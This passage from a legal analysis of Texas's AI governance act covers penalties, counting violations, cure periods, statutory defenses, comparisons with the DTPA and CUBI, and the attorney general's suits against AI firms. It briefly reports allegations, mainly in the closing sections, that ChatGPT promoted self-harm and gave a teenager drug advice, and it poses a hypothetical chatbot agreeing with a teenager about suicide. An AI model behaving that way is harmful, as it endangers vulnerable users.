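- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court finds curable, or for each breach of a cure statement
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the court finds uncurable
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a continued violation goes on

Three curable violations carry penalties of $30,000 to $36,000, and three uncurable ones carry $240,000 to $600,000. A violation that continues for 30 days adds $60,000 to $1.2 million. The statute joins the three penalties with "and", so a court would probably add the daily penalty to the others.

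The gap between the penalties for curable and uncurable violations is wider than it was in HB 1709, which set $50,000 to $100,000 for curable violations left uncured. HB 149 lowered that range but kept the one for uncurable violations. Oddly, a company that could have fixed a violation and refused now pays at most $12,000 for it, while a company that had no way to fix one pays at least $80,000, more than six times as much.

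The daily penalty largely corrects this. One violation that continues for 30 days costs $70,000 to about $1.21 million if it is curable and $140,000 to $1.4 million if it is not. Near the top of the range, the total therefore depends far more on the number of days than on whether the violation is curable.

The Act doesn't say when the daily fine starts. The version of HB 149 that Capriglione introduced applied it to someone who "was found in violation" and continued the violation. The final Act dropped those words, so the attorney general could argue that the fine runs from the first day of the violation. A company would reply that it owes nothing while it still has time to cure, so the fine can't start until the cure period ends. Counting the 60-day cure period could add up to $2.4 million to the fine.

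### What is one violation?

The largest uncertainty is how to count. Suppose the self-harm chatbot had 200 users, who held 3,000 conversations with it. Leaving out daily penalties, the developer would owe:

| One violation for each | Number | If curable | If uncurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 1 | $10,000–$12,000 | $80,000–$200,000 |
| User | 200 | $2 million–$2.4 million | $16 million–$40 million |
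| Conversation | 3,000 | $30 million–$36 million | $240 million–$600 million |

For most of the bans, the text better supports counting violations by system. Section 552.052 forbids developing or deploying a system in a certain manner, and a developer who releases one chatbot has arguably done that once. The disclosure duties, however, apply per person. A governmental agency must inform "each consumer", and a health-care provider must inform "the recipient" of the service, so the clinic with 400 uninformed patients has probably committed 400 violations. Even at the rate for curable violations, the penalties would total at least $4 million.

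Capriglione favors counting violations more broadly. In IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he compares the penalties to those under the Illinois biometric privacy law before 2024, when companies could be liable for every scan. He describes an insurer whose AI tool wrongly refuses coverage to 5,000 homeowners and says the insurer could be liable for each refusal. The penalties would total at least $50 million, or $400 million if the violations were uncurable.

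His example fits the Act poorly, because the discrimination ban exempts most insurers and a wrongful refusal violates it only if made with intent to discriminate. A court would also give little weight to an account of a bill that one legislator gave after the vote. Still, the attorney general could make the same argument against an employer that deliberately screened out 5,000 older applicants.

A judge who thinks the total penalty is too high can't go below the statutory minimum for each violation, but could count fewer violations or find them curable. The defendant could also invoke the constitutional bans on excessive fines.

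### Injunctions, costs and early rulings

The attorney general may also seek an injunction "against further violation of this chapter", wording that connects the order to what the Act prohibits. Klibanoff reported that Paxton, in the October 2026 suit against OpenAI, asked for an order blocking minors from ChatGPT and requiring a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models. Such an order would be hard to get under the Act, which doesn't prohibit offering chatbots to minors or releasing models without outside approval.

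The Attorney General's office can recover its attorney's fees, court costs and investigative expenses, which could include the cost of its civil investigative demands. For a single curable violation, these expenses could easily exceed the penalty. Paxton's office has often hired outside lawyers for its high-profile technology cases, according to Klibanoff. The Act has no matching provision for a defendant that wins.

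A defendant that believes in good faith that it hasn't violated the Act can seek an expedited hearing or a declaratory judgment, which is a ruling on what the law requires. A chatbot developer could use this to ask early whether section 552.052 covers a product that was never meant to encourage self-harm. The provision sets no timetable, and it applies only to "a defendant in an action", so it doesn't help a company still waiting to hear whether the attorney general accepts its cure. It also doesn't clearly cover a company that admits a violation but says it cured the violation in time.

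### Systems not yet deployed

Section 552.105(f) prevents the attorney general from suing to collect a civil penalty for a system "that has not been deployed", but it doesn't mention injunctions. If a startup has built an app solely to make unlawful sexual deepfakes but hasn't released it, the office could send a notice, wait 60 days and ask a court to stop the release. Section 552.104 bars "an action" of any kind during the cure period, while section 552.105(f) bars only an action "to collect a civil penalty". A court would probably treat that difference as deliberate, though the startup might argue that the legislature meant to leave unreleased systems alone.

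It is less clear when a system counts as deployed. The introduced bill defined "deploy" as "to put into effect or commercialize", and it barred penalties only while a system remained "isolated from customer interaction". The final Act has neither phrase. A developer that released a test version to 500 members of the public would have lost this protection under the introduced bill. The developer probably loses it under the Act too, since those people are already using the system, but can more easily argue that the system has not been deployed.

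### The debate over cure periods

Capriglione told IAPP that the cure period gives businesses enough time to fix a violation and that "as long as they fix the problem, they'll avoid penalties". He said the aim is not to punish companies heavily for unexpected violations when they tried in good faith to comply. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House* praised the bill for offering regulatory certainty and protection from expensive lawsuits. The fairness argument is stronger because the law is new and leaves many terms undefined, so a company may not know that it is breaking the rules. Fixing a violation quickly may also help the public more than a penalty after years of litigation.

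The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes cure periods. Writing about Texas's data privacy law, it called them a "get-out-jail-free" card for companies caught breaking the law. If a first violation carries no penalty, a company has less reason to comply before the attorney general notices.

That objection is stronger against the Act than against the privacy law, because most of the Act's bans require intent. An employer that set out to reject older applicants didn't misunderstand a new rule. It has a much weaker claim to a cure period than the clinic that forgot a disclosure, yet both get 60 days. Courts could narrow the problem by holding that switching off a discriminatory tool doesn't cure what it has already done to applicants.

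### Experience under the privacy law

The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, in force since July 2024, has a similar cure rule that also never expires. It gives companies 30 days, the same period HB 1709 proposed. According to FindLaw's *Notice of Violation of Chapter; Opportunity to Cure*, a company must also tell the affected consumer that it has addressed the violation, if it has the consumer's contact details. It must change its policies, if necessary, to "ensure" that no such violations recur, while the AI law requires only changes that "reasonably prevent" them.

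The office has used the rule often. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Leads Nation Protecting Americans Data Privacy and Security* reports that it had issued "dozens of privacy violation notices". Recipients have included TP-Link, Alibaba and CapCut, according to the office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Takes Legal Action Against Chinese Companies*, and Sirius XM, according to the news site The Record. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the notices work, because a successful cure ends without a lawsuit.

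The first suit under the privacy law came after a failed cure. The office accused Allstate and its subsidiary Arity of secretly collecting drivers' location data through other companies' apps. It sent a notice on November 29, 2024 and sued on January 13, 2025, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka. Under the AI law's 60-day rule, it would have had to wait until January 28. The office alleged that Arity had not cured the violations and sought up to $7,500 for each, according to the law blog Byte Back. EFF noted that Arity could have avoided the suit by taking basic steps, and worried that other companies would be better at avoiding enforcement.

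A cure period doesn't always keep a company out of court. In December 2025 Paxton sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL, accusing them of recording what people watched on their televisions without consent. At the same time he gave them 30 days to stop or face additional claims under the privacy law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025). The office could likewise sue an AI company under another law while the 60 days run.

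## Defenses under the Act, and the other laws the attorney general can use

A company that doesn't cure a violation in time can still defend itself in court. Section 552.105(e) of the codified Act protects a defendant if someone else misused its system or if the defendant discovered the violation in one of four ways. Section 552.105(c) adds a presumption of reasonable care, which has very little effect. These protections apply only in a lawsuit under the Act, and the attorney general's known AI cases are based on other laws.

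### Misuse by another person

A defendant "may not be found liable" if another person uses its AI system "in a manner prohibited by this chapter". Suppose a student tells an ordinary chatbot that he is writing a play, gets it to write messages urging a classmate to kill herself, and sends them to her. The defense seems to cover the chatbot's developer, but the developer barely needs it, because it never aimed to encourage self-harm and so hasn't violated section 552.052.

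Even here, the wording fits poorly, because the chapter mostly prohibits developing, deploying or distributing a system, and a student who types prompts does none of these. Read strictly, the chapter doesn't prohibit his use. A court would probably read the phrase more loosely, to cover any use that causes a harm the chapter targets, because otherwise the defense would protect almost nobody.

But the loose reading could protect too many people. The maker of an app whose only function is to make unlawful sexual deepfakes could argue that "another person" always commits the prohibited use, because users make every picture. Accepting that argument would defeat the ban in section 552.057(1). The sensible reading limits the defense to liability for what the user did and leaves the maker liable for building the app. Similarly, a vendor is protected if an employer secretly sets the vendor's hiring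 program to reject older applicants, but not if the vendor built that setting so that the employer could discriminate.

The defense helps a developer most under section 552.057(2), which bans chatbots that hold sexual conversations while posing as a child. Even if a court decides that the developer need only have intended to distribute the chatbot, the developer can still argue that a user misused the chatbot by coaxing it into the role-play.

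### Discovering a violation

The second defense protects a defendant that "discovers a violation of this chapter" through feedback, testing, state agency guidelines or an internal review.

Feedback can come from a developer, a deployer or any "other person who believes a violation has occurred", such as a customer or a journalist. Read literally, this includes the attorney general, because Texas's general rules for reading statutes define "person" to include government agencies. A court would surely reject that reading, since it would give a complete defense to any company that first learned of a violation from the attorney general's notice, and the cure period would then have no purpose. The court would more likely require the company to have discovered the violation before the attorney general pointed it out, although the Act sets no such deadline.

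Testing includes red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Testing for dangerous behavior creates records that a prosecutor could use against the developer, which gives developers a reason not to test. The defense removes part of that disincentive, but the attorney general's office could still use the test results in a suit under another law.

The third route covers violations discovered through "following guidelines set by applicable state agencies". For example, a clinic might follow state guidance on auditing its AI tools and find that it forgot to tell some patients about them. Following the guidance without finding the violation isn't enough. The Act doesn't identify the agencies. The Texas Legislature's earlier bill, HB 1709, was more specific about risk policies and pointed banks and insurers to any AI standards their state commissioners had designated.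 A companion-chatbot developer has no obvious state regulator, so it may be unable to use this route.

Oddly, the defendant doesn't have to fix the violation it discovers. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as enacted, had a similar defense, but only for a company that "discovers and cures" a violation. In Texas, an employer whose tests show that a manager set the hiring program to reject older applicants could, on a literal reading, keep using the program and escape liability. The attorney general would answer that each later use is a new violation, which the employer committed knowingly and didn't "discover". That answer is persuasive, because section 552.104 gives the same protection only to companies that cure their violations.

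### The NIST clause

The fourth route, which companies care about most, mentions the Generative AI Profile of the AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST profile), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Summaries of the Act often describe following the profile as a safe harbor in itself, meaning that a company that does so can't be liable.

A defendant that discovers a violation through "an internal review process" is protected only "if the defendant substantially complies" with the profile or another recognized framework. Compliance alone is not enough, because the company must also have found the violation.

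Suppose an employer follows the NIST profile closely, but a regional manager secretly sets its hiring program to reject older applicants. The attorney general learns of this from a tip, and the employer first hears of it in the notice. The employer isn't liable under the safe-harbor reading, but it has no defense under the narrower one because its review process missed the problem.

The narrower reading is much stronger. It follows the grammar, gives effect to the words "an internal review process," and makes the fourth item on the list match the other three, which are all ways of discovering a violation. An employer could argue that the safe harbor applies because the clause is badly drafted and the legislature plainly wanted to reward companies for managing risk, but a company that relies on the profile alone is taking a real risk.

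The narrower reading has the strange result that a company needs a framework only if it relies on an internal review. If a small clinic without a framework finds its missed disclosures while reviewing its files, it has no defense under the fourth route. It has a defense if a patient complained first, or if it can describe its review as "testing". An employee who spots and reports the problem might also count as an "other person" giving feedback. Defendants with good lawyers will probably try the first two routes before the fourth.

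### What compliance involves

NIST published the profile in July 2024. It describes 12 risks of generative AI, including false output, harmful bias, privacy breaches and abusive sexual content, and suggests about 200 actions for managing them. The actions include testing a system before release, documenting where its training data came from and planning how to respond to incidents.

It is unclear what it means to comply "substantially" with a list of suggestions. Many apply only to some companies. For example, a retailer that puts someone else's chatbot on its website can't document how the developer trained it. A court would probably ask whether the company took the actions relevant to its role and its system and kept records showing that it did. HB 1709 used the profile more precisely, tying specific duties to it, such as reporting a system's accuracy and security, and citing one numbered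 action as the standard for training-data records.

The Act refers to the "most recent version", so NIST can change what Texas companies must follow without a vote in Texas. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST revise the underlying framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The Act doesn't specify which version applies if NIST issues a new one between the violation and the trial.

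A company can instead follow another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework for AI risk. This option matters because the profile covers generative AI, and many systems under the Act, such as a program that scores job applicants, are not generative. The obvious alternatives are NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Even a detailed safety policy of the developer's own would be harder to defend as "recognized" unless other organizations had adopted it.

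### How a company can discover its own intent

Most of the Act's bans require intent, and people normally know what they intended without red-team testing. For example, an employer whose chief executive ordered the hiring program to reject older applicants can't plausibly claim to have discovered the discrimination in an audit, because it knew from the start.

The defense makes more sense for large organizations, where one employee's intent may count as the company's. If the regional manager acted secretly, head office could discover the violation through an applicant's complaint. The defense also makes sense for provisions that don't require bad intent, since a clinic can forget a disclosure and a company can collect fingerprints without realizing its consent form was missing.

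This mismatch probably comes from the Act's history. Colorado's law covered discrimination that a company failed to take reasonable care to prevent, which is the kind of problem that testing finds. HB 1709 would have imposed a similar duty. The final Act requires intent instead, but includes a defense better suited to companies that were careless.

### The presumption of reasonable care

Section 552.105(c) presumes that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", unless the attorney general proves otherwise. The presumption applies whether or not the person follows the NIST profile or any other framework. But nothing else in the chapter mentions reasonable care.

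The presumption of reasonable care comes from HB 1709, whose duty of reasonable care covered known and foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Under that bill, a company was presumed to have met the duty only if it followed the bill's other requirements, such as writing risk policies and impact assessments. HB 149 kept the presumption but removed the duty and the conditions. The presumption is almost no help to a deployer accused of intentional discrimination, because a deployer can take reasonable care and still intend to discriminate.

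The presumption may have one real use. CUBI, the state's biometric law, requires businesses to store biometric identifiers with reasonable care, and a CUBI violation also violates the Act. If hackers steal a gym's stored fingerprints and the attorney general sues under the Act, the gym could argue that the presumption applies. The office would reply that this duty comes from CUBI, in chapter 503, and isn't "required under this chapter". It could also avoid the argument by suing under CUBI instead.

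### How the DTPA and CUBI compare

The DTPA and CUBI are both easier for the attorney general to use than the Act.

| | The Act | DTPA | CUBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Intent, for most bans | None for deceptive practices in general; knowledge or intent for some listed ones | None |
| Before the attorney general sues | Written notice and 60 days to cure | Contact at least seven days ahead, with exceptions; no right to cure | No notice or cure |
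| Penalty per violation | $10,000–$12,000 if curable; $80,000–$200,000 if not; daily penalties extra | Up to $10,000, and more for schemes to take money or property from people 65 or older | Up to $25,000 |
| Misuse and discovery defenses | Yes | No | No |

Under the DTPA, the attorney general has to show a false, misleading or deceptive act in trade or commerce. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that the attorney general's office reads this very broadly. In the office's view, a statement can violate the DTPA even if no consumer relied on it or was harmed. Bracewell and Syed warn that an old or obscure public statement could be enough if it doesn't match what the company does.

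If a companion chatbot came to agree with a teenager about suicide, the office would have to prove under the Act that the developer intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm. Under the DTPA, it could instead argue that an advertisement calling the chatbot safe for teenagers was misleading. The developer couldn't end the DTPA case by fixing the chatbot, because stopping the conduct after the office makes contact doesn't make the suit moot. However, the penalty for each violation is lower under the DTPA, whose usual maximum of $10,000 is the Act's minimum.

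The DTPA covers only deceptive acts in trade or commerce, so it can't completely replace the Act. A deepfake app that advertises exactly what it does clearly violates section 552.057(1), but it may not deceive its customers. A city that gives its residents social scores probably isn't engaged in trade or commerce.

In a case about biometric data, the attorney general will usually do better under CUBI than under the Act. If a gym stored its members' fingerprints without consent, the office could sue immediately under CUBI and seek up to $25,000 per violation, about twice the Act's maximum for a curable violation. The Act allows larger penalties if a court finds the violation uncurable or if daily penalties accumulate. If the gym discovered the problem through a member's complaint, it may have a defense under the Act but has none under CUBI. Neither law expressly prevents the office from seeking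 both penalties for the same fingerprints, though a court might refuse to punish the gym twice.

CUBI has already produced far more money than most AI companies would owe under the Act. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over claims that it used facial recognition without consent (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

### The enforcement record

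The attorney general's office was pursuing AI companies before the Act existed. In September 2024 it announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the office alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied breaking the law. It paid no penalty but agreed to tell customers how it calculates such figures. The Act wouldn't have helped, because it doesn't prohibit exaggerating a product's accuracy.

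In August 2025 the attorney general's office sent civil investigative demands to Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, and to Meta over AI Studio, its tool for making custom chatbots. The office was investigating whether the companies had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental-health support. The Act hadn't taken effect yet, and even now it has no general ban on chatbots that pose as therapists.

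The pattern continued after the Act took effect. Over a few days in May 2026, Paxton sued Netflix and, in a separate suit, Meta and WhatsApp under the DTPA. He also opened an investigation into Meta's AI-powered smart glasses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026). No suit under the Act had become public by early December 2026, though the office may have sent notices of alleged violations that the recipients then cured.

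Paxton filed the largest AI case so far, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County on October 23, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), the petition has one count under the DTPA and one under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, a children's online safety law, but none under TRAIGA.

The DTPA count alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it wasn't, and that the chatbot falsely presents itself as having human emotions. The SCOPE count concerns age checks and tools for parents. Texas wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation, attorney's fees, and disgorgement of money the defendants gained unlawfully. It also wants an order stopping ChatGPT from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence, Smalley reports. An OpenAI spokesperson told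 her that the company works with experts to improve its safeguards, and that AI policy should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". No ruling in the case had become public by early December.

### Why the office didn't use the Act against OpenAI

The office hasn't publicly explained its choice, but the Act would have been much harder to use. One allegation, that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users", is close to what section 552.052 prohibits. But that section requires intent, and evidence that OpenAI was careless or put growth before safety wouldn't prove it. Most of the other allegations, including those about reliability and age checks, don't describe anything the Act prohibits.

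Timing was another obstacle. To sue under the Act on October 23, the office would have had to send its notice by August 24. The petition also relies on events from before the Act took effect in January 2026, and the office can't use the Act to punish what OpenAI did before then. Two of the incidents that Bot Mutiny describes happened in 2025: a Texas teenager's death after ChatGPT allegedly gave him advice about drugs, and a shooting at Florida State University.

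The office may also simply have used an existing complaint. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 under Florida's deceptive-practices law. Both states attribute OpenAI's rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users", as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Sued by Florida AG Over Alleged Exploitation of ChatGPT Users* and Smalley show. The Florida Attorney General's complaint also describes minors addicted to a tool that "feigns human compassion", and the Texas petition uses the same phrase. Texas also had a model in its own suit against Snap, which combined the DTPA and the SCOPE Act in the same county, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*.

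Reusing a familiar pair of laws explains the SCOPE Act count better than the difficulty of using the Responsible AI Governance Act does. The SCOPE Act is an awkward fit for ChatGPT, because most of it covers services where users interact socially with one another. If the office had wanted only its safest claims, it might have left that count out.

Politics is a weaker explanation for the choice of law. Klibanoff notes that OpenAI competes with Elon Musk, who was funding Paxton's Senate campaign, and that Texas had taken no action over Musk's chatbot Grok, which users had used to make pornographic deepfakes. That might help explain whom Paxton sued, but not why he chose the DTPA, since he could have accused OpenAI under either law.

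The office could still add a claim under the Act if it sends OpenAI a notice and OpenAI doesn't cure the violation. The office would need evidence about conduct in 2026, and evidence of intent is most likely to be in the internal documents OpenAI has to hand over in the existing suit.
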